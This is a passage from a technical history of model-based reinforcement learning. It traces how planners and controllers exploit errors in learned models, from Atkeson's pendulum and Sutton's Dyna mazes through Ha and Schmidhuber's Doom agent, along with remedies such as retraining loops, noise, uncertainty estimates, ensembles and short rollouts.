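The robot's planner penalized each step by the squared distance from the person's demonstration plus the square of the hand's acceleration. The first planned movement got the pendulum a little higher than the failed imitation had. Atkeson added the new data to the model and planned again, and the third attempt swung the pendulum up. He described the behaviour as quite repeatable but gave no count of successes and failures.

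He kept λ constant within each series of trials. Values from 100 to 100,000 all worked, with little difference between them. With λ = 0, learning failed because the model could not affect the plan. The best plan by the formula is then the demonstrated movement with no acceleration of the hand, whether or not that can move the pendulum. When λ was too high, planning failed.

Even with λ = 100, a planner can keep the penalty small by spreading a mismatch over many steps. If a total mismatch D is spread evenly over N steps, the penalty is λ · N · (D/N)² = λD²/N. The movement took about two seconds at 60 samples per second, or 120 steps. With λ = 100, a plan could therefore depart from the model by a total of one radian for a penalty of about 0.8, which is less than the penalty for being one radian away from the demonstration at a single step. With λ = 100,000, the penalty for the same departure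 would be about 830.

The planner still succeeded at the upper end of this range, where it had far less freedom to depart from the model, so that freedom was probably not the only thing that helped. Atkeson had also changed the planner so that it did not run the model forward over the whole movement, which kept errors from compounding. It searched with Powell's method, which needs no derivatives. The cost function also kept the plan close to a movement that a person had shown to work, which limited how far the planner could stray to exploit model errors.

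The failure at very high λ also has two possible explanations. The planner may have started to exploit the model's errors again, or the search may have broken down numerically because a strict penalty leaves only a narrow band of acceptable trajectories. Comparing predicted and actual costs for each λ would have helped distinguish them, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

### What disobedience costs

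With λ = 1 in the made-up example, the planned state for the gentle push is 9, halfway between the target and the model's prediction. The real state is 8, and no push of that size would have reached 9. A plan that departs from the model's predictions may be impossible for the machine to carry out, even where the model is right. A mismatch of only 0.01 radians per step, always in the same direction, adds up to 1.2 radians over 120 steps.

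Atkeson's planner also produces only a list of states and actions. Differential dynamic programming yields a rule for corrections as well:

u = u\* + K · (s − s\*)

Here s\* and u\* are the planned state and action, and the matrix K determines how the action changes when the real state differs from the plan. Without such a rule, the arm performs the planned movement even if the pendulum lags behind. That was acceptable for a two-second swing, but balancing requires constant correction, so the robot learned to balance separately.

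Certainty equivalence worked well for balancing. Schaal's *Learning From Demonstration* (NIPS 1996) fitted a model to a 30-second demonstration and computed a feedback rule as if the model were exact. The same type of arm then balanced the pole on its first trial, and the robot later kept a pole up for more than an hour. The dynamics are almost linear near the upright position, and a good controller stays in the states that the demonstration covered, so the planner had little error to exploit.

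Schneider's planner is cautious because it averages over all the outcomes possible under the model, including bad ones. Atkeson's planner can disobey the model, and it does so optimistically, assuming that the real system will differ from the model in ways that improve the plan's objective value. This optimism is acceptable when the robot can let the pendulum hang down and start again, but it would be a poor way to plan for a pole that must never fall.

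Atkeson suggested raising λ as data accumulate, or setting it separately for each prediction according to the model's local confidence. He also considered smoothing the model heavily, as Thrun and colleagues had done for their gradients, but this discards detail that the data support. In *Robot learning from demonstration*, a companion paper on the same task, Atkeson and Schaal (1997) added a component that learned directly from the trials without a model. They found that it helped compensate for errors in the model's structure and for slow model learning.

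### Earlier forms of the argument

Atkeson stated plainly that planners look for model errors, but others had come close to saying so before him. Schneider had traced his crashes to plans that went outside the range of his data, and Linden and Kindermann had found their counterexamples by optimizing a network's inputs. Control engineers held a workshop on model error in Boston in June 1985, and Skelton and Owens published its proceedings as *Model Error Concepts & Compensation*.

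A few years later, Skelton gave an example in which the best prediction came with the worst result, in a report for NASA titled *Sensitivity, Optimal Scaling, and Minimum Roundoff Errors in Flexible Structure Models*. The real system responds to a command with a main delay of about one second and two further delays of ε seconds each. The model leaves out the two short delays, and if ε is small, it responds to a constant command in almost the same way as the real system.

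An engineer uses the model to design a controller u = −K · y that keeps the output y close to zero. If ρ is the weight given to control effort, the best gain according to the model is

K = −1 + √(1 + 1/ρ)

As ρ gets smaller, the gain K grows and the predicted error shrinks towards zero. The real system becomes unstable when ρ falls below about ε²/4. With delays of 0.01 seconds, this happens at a gain of about 200. The model predicts the best performance at gains above this limit, where the real output swings more and more widely. Skelton conjectured that the same happens with every linear controller that is optimal for an erroneous linear model.

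Skelton's explanation differs from Atkeson's. A planner with a noisy learned model can find false gains anywhere, whereas the error in Skelton's example is a known simplification that is harmless under gentle control. The optimizer reaches that error because better predicted performance requires stronger action. Skelton compared this to modeling a steel plate as a rigid body. The plate behaves like one under small forces but bends under large ones, so the model's accuracy depends on how hard the controller pushes. Earlier statements that optimizers exploit models may well exist.

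Skelton concluded that engineers have to alternate between modelling and controller design, because each new controller changes which model errors matter.

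## Retraining on the controller's own data: Sutton's mazes, Ross and Bagnell's helicopter

With a learned model, the alternation Skelton recommended becomes a loop. An engineer optimizes a controller against the model, runs it on the real system, adds the results to the data, refits the model and optimizes again. Atkeson's arm went through this loop before its third attempt succeeded. Engineers have since used the same loop to correct a humanoid robot's world model and to update the reward models used to train language models.

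The retraining loop makes some use of the optimizer's tendency to choose actions that the model overrates. As in the earlier example with one action, running the controller exposes these overrated actions, but not the ones that the model underrates.

### Two mazes that change

Sutton's experiments in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (NIPS 1990) show the difference clearly. An agent moved through a grid with barriers. When it reached the goal, it received a reward of 1 and returned to the start. Its forward model was a table that gave the next square and the reward for each action in each square.

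Sutton called his systems Dyna. After every real step, a Dyna agent takes k hypothetical steps, in which it picks a square and an action, looks up the result in the model, and learns from it as if it had really happened. In the version called Dyna-Q, both kinds of step use the same update:

Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + β · [r + γ · max Q(y, ·) − Q(x, a)]

Q(x, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in square x, r is the reward, y is the next square, β is the learning rate, and γ again discounts later rewards. The agent then takes the action with the highest Q. In an unchanging maze, an earlier version with k = 100 generally followed the shortest path by its fourth trip. Without hypothetical steps, the agent learned only about one more step of the route on each trip, working back from the goal.

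Sutton then changed the maze during learning. In the blocking experiment, he closed the short path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one elsewhere. In the shortcut experiment, the agent had only a long path for the first 3,000 steps. He then opened a shorter path and left the long one open. He compared three systems, all with k = 10. Dyna-AHC stores its policy separately from its value estimates, Dyna-Q− uses the update above, and Dyna-Q+ adds a bonus for exploration.

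| System | After the short path closed | After the shortcut opened |
|---|---|---|
| Dyna-AHC | Almost no further reward | Kept to the long path |
| Dyna-Q− | Found the other path | Kept to the long path |
| Dyna-Q+ | Found the other path | Found the shortcut |

In the blocking experiment, the model was too optimistic. It predicted an open path, so the agent walked into the new barrier, and the failed step corrected the table. Both Dyna-Q systems reliably found the other path after about 800 time steps. In the shortcut experiment, the model was too pessimistic because it still contained a barrier where there was now an opening. Every plan therefore avoided the place where the agent could have discovered the mistake. The long path kept producing exactly the predicted reward, much as in Schmidhuber's deadlock, and more planning with the same table would only have produced the old route again.

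Dyna-AHC failed for a different reason. Its table should also have recorded the new barrier at the first collision, so it was probably the stored policy that failed to adapt. Sutton did not explain the failure, but correcting a model evidently does not guarantee that the controller will recover.

### A bonus for actions long untried

Dyna-Q+ keeps a count n for every action in every square, the number of time steps since the agent last really took that action there. It adds a bonus to the reward in the update:

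Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + β · [r + ε√n + γ · max Q(y, ·) − Q(x, a)]

The constant ε sets how large the bonus is. Suppose an action's estimated value is 0.2 below that of the best action, and only this action has a noticeable bonus. With ε = 0.01, the agent tries it after about 400 steps, when 0.01 · √400 reaches 0.2. Halving ε quadruples the wait.

Sutton also let the agent plan with actions it had never tried, assuming that they gave no reward and left it in the same square. Planning could then carry the bonus back from a distant square to the agent's current one, so the agent could plan a whole trip to test one action. Random actions are much less likely to produce such a trip. An agent that picks one of the four directions at random 10 percent of the time has about a one in 100 million chance of taking five particular steps in a row that go against its plan.

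The bonus makes the agent retest old actions, which often means taking bad ones. Dyna-Q+ learned the original long path fastest, but then earned reward at a slightly lower rate until the shortcut opened. Sutton noted that in a maze that never changes it would eventually do worse than Dyna-Q−, and suggested a further learning process to adjust ε. Unlike Schmidhuber's curiosity reward, the bonus depends on elapsed time instead of the model's error, so it returns even for an action that has had the same result a thousand times. The agent needs to keep retesting such actions to notice a change.

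Counting is also easy in a maze. Sutton's 6-by-9 navigation grid has at most 216 combinations of square and action, while a robot with continuous joint angles almost never returns to exactly the same state.

### Why failures must run out

Like curiosity, such a bonus is risky on a physical machine. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, recalled the first crash of their autonomous helicopter project. A human pilot was exploring the limits of flight by moving the control sticks through their extreme ranges, and the strain made the rotor head disintegrate in mid-air. They proved that a learner can do without deliberate exploration if a teacher first demonstrates the task. Their algorithm has three steps:

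1. The teacher performs the task several times, and the program records the states, actions and rewards.
2. The program fits a model to all the data so far and computes a controller that is nearly optimal in that model.
3. The engineer runs the controller on the real system. If it does about as well as the teacher, the work is finished. Otherwise the program adds the new data and returns to the previous step.

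The proof uses the fact that if a controller does worse than the teacher, the model must have overestimated its return. Suppose the teacher's average return is 90 and the engineer wants to come within 8 of it. With enough demonstrations, the model's prediction of the teacher's return is off by at most 1, in this round and later ones, so the model predicts at least 89. The optimizer could have copied the teacher, so the best controller in the model also has a predicted return of at least 89. If the optimizer finds a controller within 1 of the best, that controller's predicted return is at least 88. The loop continues only if the controller's measured return is more than 4 below the teacher's. Allowing for an error of 0.5 in each measured average, the controller's actual return is then below 87, so the model has overestimated it by at least 1.

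Abbeel and Ng then show that an overestimate requires a visit to something the model has not learned. If the model's transition probabilities are off by at most d on a set of familiar states and actions, and the controller leaves this set in a run with probability at most η, then

|predicted return − actual return| ≤ H² · d · R + η · H · R

where H is the horizon and R the largest possible reward per step. In the example, with 100 steps and rewards of at most 1, a controller that the model overrates by 1 must reach a poorly modelled state and action in at least 0.5 percent of its runs. Each visit adds data there. A finite table has only so many entries, and each needs only so many visits before it is accurate, so the number of failed rounds has a limit.

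That limit can be enormous. For ten states, two actions, ten steps and rewards up to 1, their formula allows about eight trillion rounds before the controller comes within 1 of the teacher with 95 percent probability. The formula covers the worst case and doesn't predict how many rounds a real helicopter would need. Its main point is that the limit grows polynomially with the size of the problem instead of exponentially.

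The demonstration removes the need for exploration because it keeps the model from underestimating the teacher's route, the kind of pessimism that left Dyna-Q− stuck. The loop therefore can't end with a controller much worse than the teacher. It can still miss a better route that the teacher never took, so the theorem guarantees only performance that matches the teacher's. Abbeel and Ng note that even bad demonstrations are enough if they happen to visit the parts of the state space that a good controller would use.

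The theorem also assumes that the rewards are known and that one of the candidate models describes the real system exactly. For continuous systems, this means the next state must be a linear function of the action and of known features of the current state, plus random noise, which is true of few real machines.

### When no model is exactly right

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the assumption of an exact model. They first analysed what happens when an engineer fits a model once to a fixed data set and then optimizes. They measured performance by total cost, where lower is better. For the resulting controller π̂ and any other controller π′, they proved that

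cost(π̂) ≤ cost(π′) + planning error + ½ · [c(π̂) + c(π′)] · K · model error

The planning error is how much worse the optimizer's controller performs than π′ inside the model. The model error is the average error in the predicted probabilities on the training data. K equals γ/(1 − γ)² times the range of the cost per step. c(π) is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the controller π visits a pair to how often that pair appears in the data.

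The problem is c(π̂), because nobody knows where the optimized controller will go until the optimization is done. Suppose 0.1 percent of the data come from a region where the model's predictions are completely wrong, which counts as an error of 2, and the model is perfect everywhere else. Its average error on the data is then only 0.002. If the wrong predictions make the region look favorable and the new controller spends half its time there, the model's average error rises to 1, which is 500 times as much. More data of the same kind won't help if the model is too simple to fit that region along with the rest.

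Ross and Bagnell's remedy is to take half of each round's data from the current controller and half from a fixed source of exploration data, such as an expert's flights. The program keeps all the data, refits the model, computes a new controller and repeats. They adapted the method from DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm for imitating experts, and kept the name. For a controller picked at random from all the rounds, the bound becomes

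cost ≤ cost(π′) + average planning error + c(π′) · K · average model error

The factor c(π̂) no longer appears. Because half the data come from the controller, the model's average error on the controller's states is at most twice its average error on all the data. In the example, the bad region would now supply about a quarter of the round's data, raising the average error from 0.002 to about 0.5, which an engineer would notice.

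The remaining difficulty is that each refit produces a new controller, which collects data from different states. Ross and Bagnell handle this with a no-regret learning algorithm. Over many rounds, such an algorithm's average error approaches that of the best single model chosen in hindsight, whatever order the data come in. Refitting to all the data so far, with a penalty on large parameters, has this property for many types of model.

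In Ross and Bagnell's summary of the guarantee, either the loop finds a good controller, or no model of the chosen type fits the collected data well and the engineer needs a better type of model. An engineer who fits the model only once gets no such warning, because the error on the training data can be low even when the controller fails.

Keeping the share of exploration data fixed also matters. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm collects data from the teacher only at the start. If every round adds as much data as the demonstration, the demonstration makes up 2 percent of the total after 50 rounds. A model that cannot fit all the data may then become less accurate on the teacher's states as it fits the controller's, which weakens the protection against pessimism.

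The guarantee holds only if the engineer knows the cost function, can restart the system and sample the exploration data in every round, and solves each planning problem well. The exploration data must cover the states that a good controller visits, or c(π′) will be large. The bound applies to the best controller in the sequence, or to one picked at random, but not necessarily to the last.

### Hovering and flying a funnel

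Ross and Bagnell tested the loop on the helicopter simulator that Abbeel and Ng used, which has 21 state variables and four controls. The first task was to hover under random forces for 20 seconds, or 400 time steps. The forward model was linear. The controls acted immediately in one version and one step late in the other. No model based only on the current state can describe that delay exactly.

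Ross and Bagnell compared DAgger with fitting the model to exploration data alone. They tried three sources of exploration data: small random deviations from the desired flight path, an expert controller, and the same expert with noise added to its controls. Every method collected 100 transitions per round, for 50 rounds without the delay and 100 rounds with it. They repeated each experiment 20 times.

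DAgger performed well with all three data sources, with and without the delay, while fitting the model to exploration data alone worked with only one source in each case. DAgger eventually outperformed the expert, because the expert relied on a linear approximation around perfect hovering and the noise kept pushing the helicopter away from that state. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm improved on the first controller but levelled off, which Ross and Bagnell attributed to the lack of further demonstrations.

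In the other task, a "nose-in funnel", the helicopter had to circle a vertical axis four times at a radius of 5 with its nose pointing inwards. With 500 transitions per round for 100 rounds, DAgger again did well with every source and beat the alternatives. The controller based on the initial model could not perform the manoeuvre.

These are good tests of the claim that a model should learn from its own controller's flights, especially the version with the delay, where every available model was wrong. They are less informative about real machines, because Ross and Bagnell computed the expert from the simulator's true equations, one of their data sources required placing the helicopter in chosen states, and a simulated crash does no damage.

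### What each correction costs

Abbeel and Ng's proof limits the number of failures but not the damage from each one. They argued that controllers designed to do the task well are usually gentler than controllers designed to explore, and reported that none of the many dozens they had flown deliberately jerked the helicopter back and forth. But retraining reveals that an action is harmful only after the machine has performed it. Schneider avoided this by combining retraining with a cautious planner, so that his cart could gather data without dropping the pole.

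Robotics laboratories often limit the consequences of failure instead. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes robots that planned with learned video models and gathered their own data from a bin with tilted edges that kept objects from falling out. The robots could practise unattended and learned to handle many objects. But the planner still exploited errors in the model and the reward function, which made its performance inconsistent.

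### When retraining moves the error

A model that is too simple can make the loop cycle between bad actions. In the earlier example with one action, the true reward is u − u² and the exploration data lie between 0 and 0.2. If the engineer fits only straight lines, the first line rises, so the controller chooses u = 1 and receives 0. The engineer refits with half the weight on the exploration data and half on the controller's own trials. The line now falls, so the controller chooses u = 0 and receives 0 again. After six rounds at u = 0, those trials outweigh the one at u = 1, so the line rises again and the controller returns to u = 1. The reward is 0 in every round, although the exploration data contain actions worth up to 0.16.

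This is the second of Ross and Bagnell's two alternatives. The line's average error on the data has grown from less than 0.007 to about 0.05, so the engineer can at least see that a straight line is inadequate.

In tasks with many steps, even a small remaining error can make the guarantee almost useless. With γ = 0.99, the factor K is 9,900 times the range of the cost per step. A model that misplaces half a percent of the probability at each step has an error of 0.01 by Ross and Bagnell's measure, so the bound on the loss is 99 times that range. The largest possible loss is 100 times the range.

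*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) shows that such a failure also happens in practice. In its game, Shooter, a spaceship loses 1 point for each bullet it fires and gains 10 for hitting a target, or 20 if the hit is in line with the target's bullseye. The bullseyes move back and forth. The model predicts each pixel from the current image alone, so it can't predict which way a bullseye in the middle will move, though it can predict everything else perfectly.

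This defect matters even though the ship can earn points without hitting a bullseye. One misplaced bullseye produces an image that never occurs in the real game. The model has no training data for such images, so it makes more errors in the next one, and after a few steps the targets themselves disappear from the rollout. Talvitie's version of DAgger, adapted to his simple planner, played well when the bullseyes stood still, but when they moved, the model was useless for planning despite continual retraining on the controller's data.

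To fix this, he ran the model and the game side by side with the same actions, and trained the model to predict the game's next image from the model's own flawed image, so that it learned to recover from its mistakes. The controller played well even with moving bullseyes when each step of the rollout had a separate model. Ordinary retraining did better than this method when the bullseyes were fixed and a model could describe them perfectly.

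When Talvitie used one model for all the steps, the correction created new errors. If a flawed image is missing a target that is still in the game, the model learns that targets can appear out of nowhere. This makes its next rollouts worse, and those rollouts supply the next round's training data. Performance rose while the training rollouts were short and fell as they grew longer, even in the game with fixed bullseyes. Keeping the rollouts short prevented most of the damage, but Talvitie had no principled way to choose their length.

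Optimistic errors are harder to correct when they concern states that exist only in the model. Sutton's agent corrected its optimism by walking to the place that the model overrated, but an agent cannot walk to these states. Jafferjee, Imani and colleagues (2020), in *Hallucinating Value*, call them hallucinated states and argue that Dyna agents fail when they update the values of real states towards the values of hallucinated ones. *Chasing Hallucinated Value*, a University of Alberta thesis on the same hypothesis, tested four Dyna algorithms on a grid world and three standard control tasks. The three that could make such updates struggled to improve, while the one designed to avoid them seemed robust to the model's errors.

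## Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agent and the remedies of 2018–2019

Retraining corrects a model only if the controller runs on the real system between rounds. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) instead trained controllers entirely inside a learned model of a video game and used the real game only to test them. Some of the controllers moved in ways that kept the model's monsters from attacking, which doesn't work in the real game.

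### A game imitated by a network

The game is a level of Doom, a shooting game from 1993. Monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs, and the player can move left, move right or stand still. The score is the number of time steps the player survives. A game lasts at most 2,100 steps, or about a minute, and the task counts as solved when the average over 100 games exceeds 750. Training had four stages:

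1. A program played 10,000 games with random actions and recorded the images and actions.
2. A compression network learned to turn each image into 64 numbers from which it could roughly redraw the image.
3. A recurrent network, the world model, learned to predict the next 64 numbers from the current ones, the action and its memory of the game so far. It also learned to predict whether the player had just died.
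4. An evolution strategy searched for the controller that survived longest in the world model.

In the last stage, the program tested 64 controllers at a time. Each played 16 games in the model, and the program used their average survival times to decide where to search for the next 64. These games consisted only of compressed numbers, so the program did not need the real game's software or images.

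The compression network had about 4.4 million parameters and the world model about 1.7 million, but the controller had only 1,088. It multiplied each input by a weight, and the sum determined the movement. Ha and Schmidhuber kept the controller small so that most of the agent's complexity would lie in the other two networks. Its small size let them train it with an evolution strategy known to work well for up to a few thousand parameters.

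### Fireballs that went out

In early experiments, a controller learned to move so that the monsters never fired in some of the games the model simulated. Even when a fireball began to form, the controller could extinguish it by moving a certain way. The world model had learned from examples what tends to happen on the screen, but not the rules behind it, and it got even the number of monsters wrong. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that a controller like this usually fails in the real game because it relies on states far from the training data, where the model is wrong.

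To remedy this, Ha and Schmidhuber made the model's games more random. For each step, the world model produces a probability distribution over the next state, and the program draws one state from it. The distribution is a mixture of several normal distributions, so it can represent distinct alternatives, such as a monster firing or not firing. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls the randomness of the draw. In the usual scheme, the program raises the probability of each alternative to the power 1/τ, rescales the results to add up to 1, and multiplies each standard deviation by √τ.

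For example, suppose the model gives a monster a 10 percent chance of firing. At a temperature of 1 the chance stays at 10 percent, at 1.15 it rises to 12.9 percent, and at 1.30 to 15.6 percent. At 0.5 it falls to 1.2 percent, and at 0.1 to about one in 3.5 billion.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent at each of five temperatures and tested each one over 100 real games. The table gives average scores and standard deviations.

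| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random actions | – | 210 ± 108 |

The controller hardly had to exploit anything to produce the large gap at temperature 0.10. The model's monsters never fired at that setting, whatever the agent did, so almost any controller would have scored close to 2,100. Dodging therefore gave controllers almost no advantage during evolution. The real score of 193 is lower than the random policy's 210, but a difference of 17 steps could easily be chance.

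At a temperature of 1.00, where the program samples from the model's learned distribution unchanged, the controller's score in the model was 277 steps higher than its real score. At 1.15 it was 174 steps lower, and the real score was the highest of the five. That real score also beat the previous best reported score of 820 ± 58.

The standard deviations are large because some games end within seconds and others last the full minute. Averaging over 100 games reduces the standard error to about 56 steps at a temperature of 1.15, so the controller trained at that temperature probably was better than the one trained at 1.00. But the table doesn't show how much the result would change if evolution ran again at the same temperature.

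An engineer also could not have found the best temperature without the real game, because the score in the model falls with every increase in temperature, which makes 0.10 look best. The cap on the action in the earlier example had the same drawback.

### Why noise helps and why too much hurts

Many exploits need a long run of particular false predictions. Suppose a trick for holding back fireballs works only if 20 predictions in a row come out as required. If each has a 99 percent chance of doing so, the trick succeeds 82 percent of the time. If noise lowers that chance to 80 percent, the trick succeeds about 1 percent of the time. A controller that moves away from fireballs depends less on exact predictions, so evolution is more likely to select it in a noisy model.

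Noise doesn't protect against an error that the model makes every time. If the model always predicted that one corner of the room was safe, a controller could hide there at any temperature.

With too much noise, the fireballs move erratically and the agent sometimes dies whatever it does. Luck has a larger effect on each score, so evolution selects good controllers less reliably. At a temperature of 1.30, the real score dropped to 753 and its standard deviation fell from 556 to 139. Ha and Schmidhuber describe the strategy learned at this setting as less risky.

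The controller's inputs may have made the world model easier to exploit. The controller received 64 numbers describing the current image and 1,024 from the world model's memory, so it had 1,088 weights, one per input. That memory helps determine what happens next in the model. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal memory instead of only the screen. A controller could learn which patterns in the memory come before a fireball and choose actions that change them.

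They did not test this explanation by training a Doom controller without the memory. Removing it would probably also have made the controller worse at the game. In a car-racing experiment, they trained the controller in the real game, so it had no model to exploit, and adding the memory to its inputs raised the average score from 632 to 906.

### Noise in hand-built simulators

Roboticists had met the same problem in hand-written simulators. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested how much noise such a simulator needs. They built one for the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across, and fitted its constants to measurements of the real robot. They then evolved neural networks in the simulator for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving towards a lamp.

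They used three noise levels: none, the amount they had measured on the real robot, and twice that amount. They ran evolution five times for each task and noise level. They then loaded the networks onto the real robot and judged by eye, on a scale up to 10, how well its behaviour matched the simulation.

| Noise in the simulator | Match when avoiding obstacles | Match when seeking the lamp |
|---|---|---|
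| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

In a simulation without noise, one robot turned exactly 90 degrees at every wall and so circled the arena forever. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted off this route. It then hit obstacles because its network ignored the sensors on one side.

Doubling the noise led to a different exploit. One network drove the robot forward only when the sensors on both sides registered enough light, but when the robot faced the lamp, both readings were just below the threshold. In the simulator, random noise kept pushing them above it, so the robot reached the lamp. The real robot jittered from side to side, approached very slowly and sometimes backed into the wall behind it.

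A controller can therefore exploit excess noise too, which Ha and Schmidhuber don't mention. The averages are rough evidence, because there were five runs per level and the experimenters assigned the scores themselves. The two exploits are more convincing, since Jakobi and colleagues could trace each one to a specific difference between the simulator and the robot. They had also hoped that extra noise would cover up other errors in a simulator, but their evidence for this was inconclusive.

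### PILCO: averaging over what the model doesn't know

A temperature setting treats all predictions alike, including those that the data support well. A model that estimates its own uncertainty can instead spread its predictions out only where data are scarce. Schneider's cautious planner worked this way, on a grid of states. Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011), in *PILCO*, did without the grid and trained a controller with several hundred parameters. Their model was a Gaussian process, which returns a mean and a variance for each prediction. The method repeats four operations:

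1. Fit the Gaussian process to all the data recorded so far.
2. Start with a normal distribution over the initial state and compute the mean and variance of the next state, allowing for both the spread of the current state and the model's uncertainty. Treat the result as a new normal distribution and continue to the end of the rollout.
3. Average the cost over these distributions and use the exact derivatives of this average to improve the controller.
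4. Run the controller once on the real machine and add the results to the data.

The method needed 17.5 seconds of total experience on a real cart to learn to swing up a hanging pendulum and balance it. Other methods that had learned the task from scratch needed at least ten times as much.

Deisenroth and Rasmussen also tried the method on a simulated cart using the Gaussian process's mean predictions without the variances, and it failed to learn the task. The first random trials included no states near the upright position, so the predictions there were practically useless, but the method treated them as certain. The two versions differed only in their use of uncertainty, so the failure is good evidence that it mattered.

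Averaging over uncertainty doesn't always make a controller cautious. PILCO's cost for a state at distance d from the target is

c = 1 − exp(−d²/σ²)

where σ sets the width of the target region. The cost can never exceed 1, however badly a trial goes. Take σ = 1 and a single state variable. If the model predicts a miss of 2 with certainty, the cost is 0.98, but if the prediction has a standard deviation of 1, the average cost is only 0.85, because the state might turn out to be near the target. If the model predicts a direct hit, the same uncertainty raises the average cost from 0 to 0.42. The controller is therefore drawn to uncertain actions while it is far from the target and avoids them once it is close. Schneider's planner was cautious because a fall had a cost of a million.

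Like Schneider's planner, PILCO treats the model's errors at successive steps as independent, but Deisenroth and Rasmussen found in simulation that its predictions were usually not overconfident. The greater obstacle was scaling to larger problems. Their largest task, a simulated unicycle, had 12 state variables, and Gaussian processes require a lot of computation when there is a lot of data, as with video images.

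### Ensembles: several models instead of one

Neural networks can handle much more data, but an ordinary network doesn't estimate its uncertainty. In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) estimated it by training several networks on the same data, varying only their random initial weights and the order of the training examples. The networks' predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to differ where data are scarce.

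"Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization" (2018) begins by showing the failure with a single model. In a task where a simulated robot had to swim, the predicted return rose during each round of optimization while the actual return fell. The paper argues that the usual protections against overfitting, such as testing a network on held-out data, are not enough because they don't address distribution shift.

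The remedy changed three parts of the training:

- At every step of a rollout, the program picks one of the models at random to predict the next state. An error in a single model then affects only some of the steps.
- After every five updates, the program evaluates the controller in each model separately. If it has improved in fewer than 70 percent of them, the program soon stops and collects new real data.
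- The program estimates how to change the controller from the rewards in the rollouts, without using the model's gradient.

The controllers did better with 5 models than with one, better still with 10, and best with 20. On six simulated tasks, including a running humanoid, the method matched the best model-free methods (those that learn only from the real system) using about a hundredth of the data. Training the models took most of the computing time, and the slowest task took more than four days.

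How the models were combined also mattered. When the program averaged their predictions, performance on one task fell late in training, and the controller could still exploit the average, which is itself a single model with its own errors. Picking a model at random makes the next state unpredictable wherever the models disagree, much like raising the temperature only in those regions.

Kurutach and colleagues found that switching models at every step was more robust than switching only between rollouts, because using one model for a whole rollout gave the controller more opportunity to adapt to that model's errors. Switching only between rollouts would seem more realistic, since Schneider had pointed out that a smooth model makes nearly the same error from one step to the next. The extra randomness of switching at every step may have been more useful than representing the errors realistically.

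They also tested a stopping rule based on the actual return, which is not normally available during optimization. It was not the best rule, because it stopped too early, so the controller explored too little and the models learned from poorer data. Some overestimates are useful if the controller then acts on them in the real environment, as in Ross and Bagnell's retraining loop.

An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share. Networks of the same design, trained on the same records, may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

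### Short rollouts from real states

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), which limits how far the controller can get from the data. MBPO picks a state from the records of the real system, runs the current controller in the model for a few steps from there, and stores the result. It then trains the controller on a mixture of real and model data. Sutton's Dyna agents had done the same with single steps from recorded squares.

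Rollouts that start from real states can be shorter than the task. A single rollout of a 1,000-step task would chain 1,000 predictions, but short rollouts can cover the task in pieces because the records contain states from its beginning, middle and end. In the earlier formula for compounding errors, with L = 1.2, the error after five steps is at most about 7 times the one-step error, compared with 187 times after twenty steps.

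A five-step rollout doesn't include later rewards, so a critic has to estimate them. The controller can then exploit the critic's errors as well as the model's. Jafferjee and colleagues, for example, blamed Dyna's failures on the misleading values of hallucinated states. Short rollouts reduce this danger because they end closer to real data.

Janner and colleagues began with a mathematical guarantee that each round of training would improve the controller, but it was too pessimistic to be useful. It implied that real data from earlier controllers were always preferable to model data from the current one, so there was no reason to use the model. They justified short rollouts only after adding a measurement of how well the model generalizes to new controllers.

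In their experiments, MBPO needed less real data than earlier model-based methods and matched the final performance of the best model-free ones. It also worked on tasks with horizons so long that other model-based methods failed completely.

*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) points out that the records affect these rollouts in two ways. The model learned from the records, so they determine where it is accurate. They also supply the starting states, so each rollout begins where the model is likely to be reliable, though it may move further from those states the longer it continues. The 2024 method therefore estimates where the model is reliable and adjusts the rollouts to match, much as Thrun and colleagues had proposed adjusting the length of a plan.

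### Penalties when no new data can come in

These methods collect new data as they go, so real trials can expose many of the remaining errors. In offline reinforcement learning, the engineer has only a fixed set of records, for example of past medical treatments, and can't try out a doubtful action. Two algorithms from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, therefore penalize uncertainty itself. MOPO subtracts a multiple of the estimated uncertainty from each predicted reward:

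penalized reward = predicted reward − λ · uncertainty

MOReL instead ends the rollout with a large penalty when the members of an ensemble disagree by more than a set amount. These algorithms avoid uncertain actions even if the likely outcomes are good, whereas Schneider's planner avoided them only if they might lead to a fall.

The strength of the penalty, λ, is hard to choose because the records contain no evidence about which value is right. In the earlier example with one action, the first model's predicted reward rises by 0.8 per unit of u, and the data end at u = 0.2. Suppose the uncertainty beyond that point is (u − 0.2)². With λ = 4, the controller chooses u = 0.3 and receives a reward of 0.21. With λ = 1.33, it happens to choose the best action, u = 0.5. With λ = 0.5, it chooses u = 1 and receives no reward.

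### From "model bias" to "model exploitation"

Deisenroth and Rasmussen called the problem "model bias", meaning that a method assumes its learned model is accurate enough, and cited Schneider's paper as an earlier discussion of it. Kurutach and colleagues still used the term in 2018, but they also wrote that the controller "exploits" regions with little data. Ha and Schmidhuber used the word "cheating" and called their model "exploitable".

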